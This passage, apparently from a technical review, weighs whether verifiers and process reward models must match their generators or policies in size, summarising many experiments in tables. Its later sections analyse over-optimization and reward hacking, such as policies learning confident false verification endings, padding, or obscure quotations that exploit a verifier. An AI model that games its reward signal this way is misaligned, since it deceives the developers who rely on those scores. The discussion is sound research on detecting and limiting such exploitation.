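| Hard | 10–30% | Weak. In mathematics, judging accuracy levels off near 0.65 |
| Medium | 40–50% | Strong and almost linear, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Linear at first, then much steeper for verifiers that solve about 90% themselves |

The paper's introduction describes the easy and hard patterns the other way round, but its detailed results match the table.

Judging accuracy here is balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR), so filtering helps whenever it is above 0.5. On hard problems that the generator gets right 20% of the time, a verifier with a TPR and TNR of 0.65 would still be useful, because about 32% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. But a better solver would be barely better at judging. On the hard ordinary-language problems, verifiers scored below 0.5, so a solution they accepted was less likely to be right than one picked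 at random.

The verifiers' written reasoning helps explain the link between solving and verifying. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a verifier with the wrong answer would reject a correct solution. On hard problems, verifiers made a mistake in their own solving in 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution. A discriminative PRM can't write out a solution to compare against, so its judgements may depend less on whether it could solve the problem. Its hidden states could still contain a rough guess at the answer, though.

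Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that the 7B model came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. This was mainly because GPT-4o added little in these cases. Neither model raised accuracy by more than about ten points, and often the gain was smaller. GPT-4o was clearly better on problems of medium difficulty with weaker generators, where filtering was most valuable.

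### A 7B PRM judging a 72B generator

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test for discriminative PRMs, using their 7B and 72B PRMs to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct generators of the same two sizes. On average over seven benchmarks, the 7B PRM did better than majority vote on the 7B generator's solutions but slightly worse on the 72B generator's. They take this as a sign that a 7B PRM struggles to supervise a 72B model.

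The table gives those averages (%) with and without one benchmark, MMLU STEM. It also includes three Chinese-language benchmarks that the team tested separately.

| Benchmarks | Generator | Majority vote | 7B PRM | 72B PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 7B | 66.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| All seven | 72B | 70.2 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
| Six, without MMLU STEM | 7B | 65.0 | 66.4 | 67.3 |
| Six, without MMLU STEM | 72B | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
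| Three in Chinese | 7B | 79.7 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Three in Chinese | 72B | 83.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

With the 72B generator, the 7B PRM beat the vote on five of the seven benchmarks. It lost by 1.1 points on Minerva Math (three of 272 problems) and by 8.5 points on MMLU STEM. The MMLU STEM loss pulls its average below the vote's. Without that benchmark, the two PRMs tie on average, one point above the vote.

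Excluding a benchmark after seeing the results can lead to the wrong conclusion. Excluding MMLU STEM has some justification, because it includes science questions and the PRMs were trained only on mathematics. The 72B PRM also scored 2.6 points below the vote on it, so matching the generator's size didn't solve the problem. The Chinese benchmarks are better evidence because they need no exclusions. On these, the 7B PRM scored 1.2 points above the vote and came within 0.1 points of the 72B PRM.

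The 72B PRM had a smaller advantage over the 7B PRM when they judged the 72B generator than when they judged the 7B one. The advantage fell from 1.7 points to 0.8 across all seven benchmarks, from 0.9 to almost nothing on six, and from 1.3 to 0.1 on the Chinese ones. If a verifier had to match its generator in size, the advantage should have been largest with the 72B generator. The decline resembles the narrowing gap between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o with strong generators. It could mean that neither PRM can detect many of the larger generator's errors.

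At least one of the 72B generator's eight solutions was right for 77.5% of problems, so a perfect verifier would have scored nearly seven points higher than either PRM.

With the 72B generator, the 7B PRMs trained on human labels and on Math-Shepherd labels also scored below the vote, by 0.8 and 0.7 points respectively. They fell further below it with the 7B generator, by 1.3 and 1.9 points, so a size mismatch can't be the main reason for the gap.

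Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a generative verifier, did no better than the 7B PRM. It marked each step of the 72B generator's solutions, and the team picked the solution with the highest share of steps marked correct. This gave 69.0% accuracy, compared with the PRM's 69.9%. When the same judge compared solutions in pairs, accuracy fell to 67.7%. QwQ-32B-Preview reached 70.3% with pairwise comparisons, so a reasoning model with less than half the generator's parameters did better than the larger general model.

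The 7B PRM was trained on solutions from 7B and 72B models in the generator's family, with labels filtered by a 72B judge. A 7B PRM trained only on a small model's solutions might do worse on a 72B generator's mistakes.

The number of candidates also matters. In a test with 64 solutions per problem from the 7B generator, on a slightly different set of six benchmarks, the 7B PRM averaged 56.1%, the vote 56.3%, and the 72B PRM 59.2%. The small PRM thus lost its advantage over the vote even with a generator of its own size. Most of its shortfall came from AMC 2023, a competition set with only 40 problems, where it got four fewer right than the vote.

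### Guided search depends more on the verifier

A more capable PRM seems to help more when it guides the generator step by step. Zhang and colleagues ran their guided search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of the two PRMs. The table compares the search's accuracy (%) on the seven benchmarks with that of a majority vote over eight complete solutions.

| Method | All seven | Without MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|
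| Majority vote | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Search with the 7B PRM | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Search with the 72B PRM | 66.6 | 65.1 |

Even with a 7B generator, the 72B PRM scored about three points higher than the 7B PRM. Matching the generator's size wasn't enough to make search worthwhile here. The 7B PRM's entire advantage over the vote came from MMLU STEM, the benchmark that lowered its results most with the 72B generator. Skywork's 7B PRM scored 62.2%, slightly below the vote.

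A verifier's mistakes probably do more harm in this kind of search, which keeps only one partial solution, because a single bad choice can lead every later step in the wrong direction. In best-of-8, a PRM that underrates one good solution may still choose another. The results don't include a search with a 72B generator, so they don't show whether a 7B PRM could guide a much larger model.

### Earlier experiments with unequal sizes

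Researchers have tested generators and verifiers of different sizes since the first work on verifiers for mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues separately varied the sizes of a GPT-3 generator and an outcome verifier on grade-school problems. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification was still effective when the verifier was far smaller than the generator.

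That comparison is weaker evidence about verification than it seems, because a large generator gets more answers right before any checking. Suppose a small generator is right 20% of the time, and its large verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8. Filtering raises accuracy to 53%. If a large generator is right 50% of the time, and its small verifier has a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.6, filtering raises accuracy to 67%. The pair with the large generator is more accurate, even though its verifier adds only 17 percentage points, compared with 33 for the large verifier.

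Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking solutions thoroughly. This would explain why a small verifier was enough, and it fits the finding that weak generators make obvious mistakes. Their generators were weak by current standards, and simple cues might work less well on the more consistent errors of newer models.

The 6B verifier's accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400 and then fell, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

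*TinyGSM* (2023), which used much smaller models, instead found that enlarging the verifier helped more than enlarging the generator. Going from 125M to 1.3B parameters improved performance on grade-school problems by 7.2% for the verifier and 5.1% for the generator. These figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide. A 125M verifier may be too small to judge solutions well, which could explain why enlarging it helped more.

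### Judging problems harder than the training set

A verifier can also be useful on problems harder than any it saw in training. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained generators and verifiers on the easier levels of MATH (1 to 3) and tested them on all five. Both started from the 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, a model family with extra pretraining on mathematics. The main verifiers learned from both human step labels and checks of the final answer.

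The 34B verifier significantly improved the 7B generator's results, and the 7B verifier still improved the 34B generator's results. Sun and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare.

The verifiers improved on majority vote more at levels 4 and 5 than at the easier levels, which is evidence against a strict form of the skill claim. A 7B generator trained on the same easy problems solved only 12.2% of the level 4 and 5 problems in a single attempt, but a 7B verifier built from the same base model could still help choose among solutions to them.

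A weighted vote probably made this easier. Each solution's vote counts in proportion to its score, so a verifier can help even if it is often wrong about individual solutions. Taking the highest-scoring solution worked less well in these experiments. With verification over 1,024 candidates per problem, the 34B generator scored 52.5% on MATH-500, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote over 256 candidates. Some of that difference may come from the extra candidates.

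The verifiers transferred best to harder algebra and precalculus and worst to counting and probability, possibly because a verifier can often check algebra line by line, while counting problems require it to notice what a solution has left out.

Verifiers for programs showed a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues trained an ORM on introductory programming problems and had it choose among 16 programs from Code Llama 34B, a generator the same size as the ORM. On 300 harder, interview-level problems, the share solved completely rose from 3.3% with one program to 10.7% with the ORM's choice.

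### PRM search with generators from 0.5B to 72B

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, paired existing PRMs of 1.5B to 72B parameters with generators of 0.5B to 72B. They tried best-of-N and two kinds of guided search, with up to 256 candidates in most tests. They report results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the 7B and 72B PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
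|---|---|---|
| One solution | 76.8 | 13.3 |
| With the 7B PRM | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| With the 72B PRM | 91.0 | 36.7 |

The 7B PRM provided most of the larger one's benefit. It raised the MATH-500 score by 11.2 points, compared with 14.2 for the larger PRM. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the two differed by one problem.

Liu and colleagues also report the best result they found for each size of Qwen2.5 generator. The last column of the table shows the share of majority vote's errors that the PRM removed, calculated from their MATH-500 figures.

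| Generator | One solution | Majority vote | Best result with a PRM | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 55% |
| 1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 54% |
| 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 46% |
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 45% |
| 14B | 80.2 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 38% |
| 32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 28% |
| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 36% |

The gain over majority vote shrank from 29 points with the 0.5B generator to about five with the 72B one. Much of the decline is because larger generators leave fewer errors to fix. The share of errors removed also fell, but less steeply, as one would expect if the remaining errors were harder to detect. The figures are probably optimistic, since identifying the best strategy as the team defines it requires knowing the right answer.

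Liu and colleagues say in their conclusion that a 7B PRM can achieve strong results with a 72B generator, but they report results by generator size without naming the PRM behind each figure. The 7B generator's best result, 91.0%, matches the result with the 72B PRM, so the 72B generator's 91.8% may also come from the larger PRM. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are clearer evidence that a 7B PRM can help a 72B generator.

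Size alone didn't determine which PRMs worked. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, search using the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, which have 7B or 8B parameters, did worse than majority vote. Search using Skywork's 7B PRM or either of the two Qwen PRMs improved steadily as it considered more candidates. Accuracy on MATH rose with a PRM's measured ability to find errors, but the gains were smaller among the better PRMs.

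The best way to use a PRM also depended on the generator's size. Small generators did better with guided search, while the 72B generator did best with best-of-N at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models don't need help with each step. A developer whose verifier is weaker than the generator is therefore probably better off letting the generator finish its solutions before scoring them.

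### A 1.5B verifier for a 32B generator

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has the largest size gap between verifier and generator among these experiments. Its verifier, built from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, judges solutions from the 32B model in the same series, which has about 21 times as many parameters. The verifier is discriminative and gives one score per solution, so it is an ORM, not a PRM.

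They trained the verifier on solutions from ten reasoning models, including the 32B generator. The training loss pushed it to score each correct solution above each incorrect one for the same problem. The verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it.

The team used the scores in best-of-N, in a weighted vote, and in a third method called pessimistic verification. This method averages the scores for an answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions reached it:

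average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of candidates and n is the number that gave this answer.

The table adds invented scores to the eight attempts at the fraction problem from the earlier best-of-N example.

| Answer | Solutions | Score of each | Total score | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 14 (correct) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

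Majority vote returns 7, and best-of-8 returns 21 because the verifier scored one wrong solution too highly. The weighted vote and pessimistic verification both return the correct answer, 14. The verifier's scores are accurate enough to correct the vote, though not reliable enough to choose a solution on their own.

The real results followed this pattern. The next table gives accuracy (%) with 32 candidates per problem. LiveBench Math is a benchmark designed to avoid problems that models have seen in training.

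| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the verifier did worse than majority vote on all three mathematics tests, by up to 5.8 points. Combining the verifier with the vote gave better results than the vote alone on all four tests, by about one to two and a half points. The gains on AIME are less certain than the narrow reported error ranges suggest, because each year's competition has only 30 problems. Those ranges come from resampling solutions to the same problems, so they don't show how much the results would vary on new ones.

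Montgomery and colleagues also tested the verifier with generators of 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters from the same series. The combined methods beat majority vote at every size, including when the generator was larger than the verifier.

Zhang and colleagues' 7B PRM scored 0.3 points below majority vote with the 72B generator, but they used best-of-8, which ignores how many solutions agree. A weighted vote might have done better than either method. When Liu and colleagues tested Skywork's 7B PRM on MATH-500, taking the highest-scoring solution gave 83.0% to 85.8%, depending on how they combined the step scores, while weighted votes gave 86.6% to 87.0%. Majority vote alone reached 86.8%, however, so the PRM added at most 0.2 points.

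The small verifier also used very little compute. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 1,434 seconds on one processor, and scoring them took 1.66 seconds. Scoring increased the number of arithmetic operations by 2%.

The team compared the 1.5B verifier with Heimdall, a generative verifier built from the same 32B checkpoint as the generator. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took over 50% more operations than generating the solutions. When both methods had the same total compute budget, the 1.5B verifier usually did better because it left more computation for generating candidates. But Heimdall did better once the budget was slightly larger than the computation needed to generate 32 solutions, provided it checked each solution twice. A verifier as large as the generator can therefore be the better choice when computation is plentiful. This comparison doesn't isolate the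 effect of size, because Heimdall also generates reasoning before its verdict.

### Which claim survives?

A verifier does not need to be as large as its generator to be useful. Much smaller verifiers can improve on majority vote, and a verifier larger than its generator can still miss most of the generator's errors.

A verifier also doesn't strictly need to be as good at solving problems as the generator it judges. The 1.5B verifier started from the weakest of the four generators it judged, and it still helped the strongest. Among prompted generative verifiers, however, models that solve more problems usually judge better, especially at medium difficulty. The evidence for discriminative PRMs is indirect, because none of these experiments compared how well a PRM's starting checkpoint solved the test problems with the PRM's accuracy as a judge. Good training labels could therefore matter more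 than skill at solving.

The experiments mostly used generators from 2025 or earlier. Even the 72B PRM did badly on the harder solutions in Hard2Verify, so a small verifier that works with a 72B model from 2024 may not be much use with a current frontier model. It may also be less safe as a source of rewards in training, where the policy can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

A developer can test a pair of models by measuring the verifier's TPR and TNR on the generator's own solutions. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of 200 correct solutions and rejects 17% of 200 incorrect ones. The two rates add up to 1.07, with a standard error of about 0.03, so it is only fairly certain that filtering helps at all. If the verifier instead rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions, the sum would be 1.58, and filtering would almost certainly help on similar problems.

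## Does a verifier need to be larger when its scores train the policy?

A larger verifier usually trains a somewhat better policy, but a verifier smaller than the policy can still be useful. Two experiments trained policies with discriminative PRMs of different sizes, and the larger PRM produced the better policy in each, although one reports small and uncertain differences and the other gives only a graph. Most of the remaining evidence comes from models that score whole answers or compare pairs of them. The verifier's training data and how its scores are used in the reward can matter more than its size.

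### Why training is harder on a verifier

In best-of-N, a verifier's mistake can lead to a wrong answer on one problem, but it doesn't change the generator. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce more of whatever scores highly, including solutions the verifier overrates.

Suppose 49% of a policy's solutions to the fraction problem are correct and score 0.8, while 50% are wrong and score 0.2. The last 1% are also wrong, but they end with a confident "check" that leads the verifier to score them 1.0. Best-of-8 still returns the right answer 92% of the time, because it draws at least one of these overrated solutions only about 8% of the time.

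A common training objective maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The ideal policy for this objective multiplies each solution's original probability by exp(b × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger b. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this formula as an idealised version of reinforcement learning. In the invented example, it gives these results:

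| b | Average score | Correct solutions | Overrated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original policy) | 0.50 | 49% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 90% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 87% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 47% | 53% |
| 40 | 1.00 | 2% | 98% |

The average score keeps rising while accuracy peaks and then collapses, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the policy was still improving. A better verifier would delay the collapse but not prevent it. If only 0.1% of the original solutions were overrated, overrated solutions would make up half the policy's output at a b of about 31 instead of about 19.

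The example also leaves out drift. As the policy changes, its solutions become less like the verifier's training data. A larger verifier could help by making fewer mistakes on solutions that resemble that data, or by scoring solutions that differ from it more accurately.

### Over-optimization

Researchers call this pattern over-optimization. To measure it, they need a more trusted "gold" judge whose scores are not used to train the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model as the gold judge in place of people. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

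*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their law as

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's parameter count and on how much data it was trained on. Gao and colleagues found the effect of size more regular than the effect of data.

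The gold reward peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β exp(α/β − 1). With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. If a larger reward model lowered β to 0.3, the peak would rise to 3.1, at a distance of 10.3. A modest improvement in the constants could therefore allow much more training before quality declines.

The 2024 work, which studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A small verifier that did the same would reward a policy for padding its solutions.

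Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured over-optimization in creative writing. Generative judges chose the better of two stories, and a 32B judge served as the gold standard. The researchers rated each version of the policy on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. In one run, they trained a 4B policy with a 4B judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. By the gold ratings, the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one.

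### PRMs of different sizes

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers for discriminative PRMs. Its PRM has a scoring head that rates every token, and the PRM is trained alongside the policy. Training raises the PRM's scores for solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for the policy's own correct solutions, and lowers them for the policy's failed attempts. The policy's reward combines an answer check with the PRM's score.

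The table shows the policy's average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Answer checks only | With a smaller PRM | With a PRM of the policy's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 31.7 | 31.8 (1.5B) | 33.5 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 38.4 | 38.7 (1.7B) | 41.6 |

These results suggest that a PRM about half the policy's size or smaller adds almost nothing, but the evidence is weak because most of the larger PRM's advantage over the smaller one comes from one or two benchmarks. With the 4B policy, over 80% of the advantage comes from the competition sets AIME and AMC, and the AIME gap is about two problems out of 30. With the 3B policy, more than half comes from MATH-500, where even the larger PRM did slightly worse than answer checks alone (62.4% against 63.6%).

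The main tests also used a single answer per problem, generated by always taking the likeliest next token. When Wu, Zhu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers instead, the gain from the larger PRM shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7 for the 3B policy and from 3.2 to 1.2 for the 4B policy. They don't report results for the smaller PRMs under this steadier measure. The baseline is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists lower scores for the 3B policy with answer checks only. Those scores average 30.7%, which would put the 1.5B PRM about one point ahead of the baseline.

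Each larger PRM started from the same base model as its policy, while each smaller one started from a different checkpoint. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of size from any benefit of starting as a copy of the policy. The PRM's score also had a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1, compared with 1 for the answer check. This limits how far the policy can exploit the PRM, and probably also how much a better PRM can help.

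In the other experiment, described earlier, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared backbones of 1.7B to 8B, and the larger PRMs also did better in reinforcement learning. The two experiments favour larger PRMs, but only within a narrow range of sizes. Neither tested a small PRM with a policy of 32B or more, where a mismatch in size might matter most.

### A frozen verifier from 1.7B to 32B

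Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, tested a wider range of verifier sizes on a different task, answering questions about long documents. The policy quotes passages from the document as it reasons. A frozen Qwen3 model then measures how much easier each quotation is to predict when it has the question and the document. The reward for a quotation is

1 − (loss with the question and document) / (loss without them),

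where the loss is the average negative log-probability of the quotation's tokens. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 0.6, the reward is 0.8. The policy receives the average over its quotations, in addition to rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

The table gives accuracy (%) on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Reward | 8B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
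| Answer and format only | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| With a 1.7B verifier | 34.6 | 35.1 |
| With a 4B verifier | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| With a 32B verifier | 36.8 | 36.1 |

The 4B verifier provided 85% of the 32B verifier's benefit for the 8B policy and 89% for the 4B policy. Moving from the 4B to the 32B verifier added about 0.6 points for each policy, or three questions. The 1.7B verifier provided 83% of the benefit for the 4B policy but only 44% for the 8B policy. This may mean that a larger policy needs a larger verifier, but two policies are too few to establish it.

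The reward formula mattered more than the verifier's size. Yu and colleagues also tried rewarding the absolute fall in loss, which would be 2.4 in the example above. The policy could then raise its reward by quoting long or obscure passages that were hard to predict without the document. Accuracy was about 3.8 points lower than with the relative formula for both policies. By comparison, replacing the 1.7B verifier with the 32B one raised accuracy by 2.2 points for the 8B policy and 1.0 for the 4B policy.

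These results are only loosely relevant to PRMs. The verifier was not trained as a judge, and a high score means that a quotation depends on the document, not that the reasoning is correct. The verifier's task is also text prediction, which language models learn in pretraining, so a 4B model may be closer to its limit on this task than at finding a subtle error in a proof.

### Judges larger than the policy

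Raychev and colleagues paired policies of 0.6B to 8B with judges of 0.6B to 14B. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Others gave only a verdict, which makes them more like discriminative verifiers.

They fitted a formula to the results in which each doubling of a model's size adds a fixed number of gold Elo points. These are the gains for each run's five best versions:

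| Type of judge | Gain per doubling of the policy | Gain per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning first | 119 | 116 |

A 136-point gain means the gold judge would pick the better policy's story about 69% of the time. The judge's size seems to matter nearly as much as the policy's, and increasing it still helped when the judge was larger than the policy. With verdict-only judges, a 4B policy reached a rating of 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. That is about 90 points per doubling of judge size, less than the fitted slope. With judges that reasoned first, the policy's rating was slightly higher with the 8B judge (1,488) than with the 14B one (1,437).

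Raychev and colleagues warn against treating the slopes as a scaling law. The formula's six coefficients were fitted to only 16 runs, one for each combination. The gold judge also picked the best versions of each policy, and nobody has tested the formula on new sizes.

The runs also can't show whether a larger policy needs a larger judge. Some used judges of different sizes with a 4B policy, and others used policies of different sizes with a 4B judge, but none changed both. Using the formula means assuming that a larger judge adds the same number of points for every policy.

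The gold ratings can also miss problems. When a 4B verdict-only judge trained a 4B policy, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version began with the same line. In mathematics, an answer check would at least limit how far quality could fall unnoticed.

Aouad and colleagues add less about size than their range of models suggests. They trained reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters to score whole responses, with a 70B reward model as the gold judge. Their aim was to measure the effect of training data. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

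√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of preference comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. With K large enough, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit by only about 40%.

The law fitted the shape of the curve well at all three sizes, but a good fit doesn't show how high the curve is, and Aouad and colleagues don't estimate the gain from a larger reward model. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one, so their experiments leave out the drift that makes training harder. For PRMs, the most useful implication is that a developer with few labels should stop training earlier, whatever the backbone size.

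### Larger policies with the same reward model

If a verifier has to grow with its policy, a verifier of fixed size should help larger policies less. Hou and colleagues saw this with reward models that score whole answers. Training with a 32B reward model improved a 9B policy by an average of 4.4 points across mathematics, programming and science, but improved a 200B policy by only 1.9 points.

The larger policy started from a higher level and had fewer errors left to fix, so the mismatch in size may not be the only reason it gained less. Hou and colleagues also saw gains shrink as the policy grew, even though their 200B reward model was as large as the largest policy.

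They also trained a 9B policy with reward models of two sizes, using two reinforcement learning methods. Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks. The table gives its accuracy (%) after training.

| Method | Solutions per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

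The larger reward model was better every time, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. On MATH, its advantage was 2.1 and 1.3 points with four solutions per prompt, but only 0.5 and 0.1 with sixteen, so sampling more solutions may replace some of the benefit of size. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model trained the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest this happened because the larger one fitted noise in the preference data. They did not train a policy with a PRM, because theirs generalised poorly to subjects without step labels.

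In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the effect of a larger policy depended on the type of judge. With a 4B judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8B policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their peaks at the end, around step 460. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But with a 4B verdict-only judge, the 8B policy kept improving until about step 450 and got the highest rating of any run.

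### When the more accurate verifier trains a worse policy

A larger verifier is usually more accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched pairs. A 4B judge trained for 250 steps was 79.2% accurate, yet it produced a better policy than the same judge trained for 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate.

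In the first comparison, the two types of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the result. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model and may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When a different 235B model compared 80 pairs of stories, it picked the one from the verdict-only runs 42 times, close to an even split.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* provides similar evidence for discriminative PRMs. In its reinforcement learning experiments, the policy usually learned from answer checks, and the PRM supplied rewards only when every sampled solution to a problem was wrong. The table shows how well each PRM finds errors and how accurate the policy trained with it was, on average, across six mathematics benchmarks.

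| PRM | Size | ProcessBench F1 | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' PRM | 7B | 70.5 | 63.3 |
| Break-and-repair PRM | 4B | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Break-and-repair, step labels only | 4B | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary PRM, step labels only | 4B | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Break-and-repair, answer labels only | 4B | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| PRM trained partly on its own guesses | 4B | 2.1 | 61.8 |
| No PRM | – | – | 63.0 |

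The 7B PRM was the best at finding errors, but training with the 4B break-and-repair PRM produced a better policy. The PRM that found almost no errors did less harm than the ordinary one trained on human step labels.

However, nearly all of the 4B PRM's lead over the 7B one comes from AIME and AMC. On the four larger benchmarks, the two scored within 0.2 points of each other and slightly below training with no PRM. The ordinary PRM did clearer harm, lowering accuracy on those four benchmarks by 3.4 points. A poor PRM can therefore be worse than none, even when it is applied only to problems the policy can't yet solve.

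*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) helps explain why a reward model's accuracy doesn't always predict how useful it is for training. The paper bounds how quickly good answers become more likely during training. A central term in the bound is p²(r − V), where p is an answer's current probability, r is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. The speed of learning therefore depends on how far apart the rewards are, not just on their order, which is all that ranking accuracy measures.

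In a simple example, a policy has two possible solutions to each problem, one correct and one wrong. Verifier A always scores the correct one 0.52 and the wrong one 0.48, so it ranks every pair correctly with a gap of 0.04. Verifier B scores them 0.9 and 0.1 on nine problems out of ten, but reverses those scores on the tenth. Its average gap is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. The policy therefore initially improves about 16 times as fast with B, although B pushes it towards the wrong solution on one problem in ten.

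GRPO's rescaling of rewards removes much of this difference. If there were only two possible solutions, the size of the gap would cancel completely. But it still matters which solutions the verifier misjudges. Misjudging a kind of solution that the policy often writes, or can easily learn to write, does more damage than misjudging a kind it never writes. A fixed benchmark usually weights both mistakes equally.

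### Can updating a small verifier replace size?

Updating the verifier on the policy's latest solutions directly addresses drift. If the policy starts ending wrong solutions with a confident but false verification step, answer checks will mark those solutions as wrong, and the verifier can learn to score them lower. A larger frozen verifier has to recognise these endings without having trained on them. PRIME's results support updating, since a PRM trained alongside the policy was more useful than the same PRM left frozen.

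Updating a PRM alongside the policy doesn't seem to make up completely for a smaller size. Both sizes of PRM in *rePIRL* kept training with the policy, and the smaller ones still did worse. But the updating method mattered about as much as size. When Wu, Zhu and colleagues stopped using the policy's own correct solutions as positive examples, the 3B policy's average fell from 33.5% to 31.7%, almost exactly the result with the 1.5B PRM.

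A frozen verifier can also be good enough for some training runs. Wu, Zhu and colleagues froze a finished 4B PRM and used it to train a new 4B policy on MATH without answer checks. The policy did about as well as one trained with answer checks, although the team had to penalize badly formatted answers to discourage the policy from exploiting the PRM. They didn't repeat this with a smaller PRM.

A fair test would compare a small verifier that keeps training with a larger frozen one that uses the same amount of computation or memory. Updating a verifier takes roughly three times as much computation per token as scoring alone, and about eight times as much memory per weight. A 1.5B verifier that keeps training therefore uses about as much computation as a frozen 4.5B verifier and as much memory as a frozen 12B one. Neither *rePIRL* nor PRIME includes such a comparison.

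Updating the verifier also requires reliable new labels. Answer checks are easy to run in mathematics, but they miss flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, so the policy could still learn it. For proofs and other work without a checkable answer, people or another model would have to provide the labels. If that model has to be large to judge the policy's latest solutions, the developer still needs a large verifier, even if a small one supplies the rewards.
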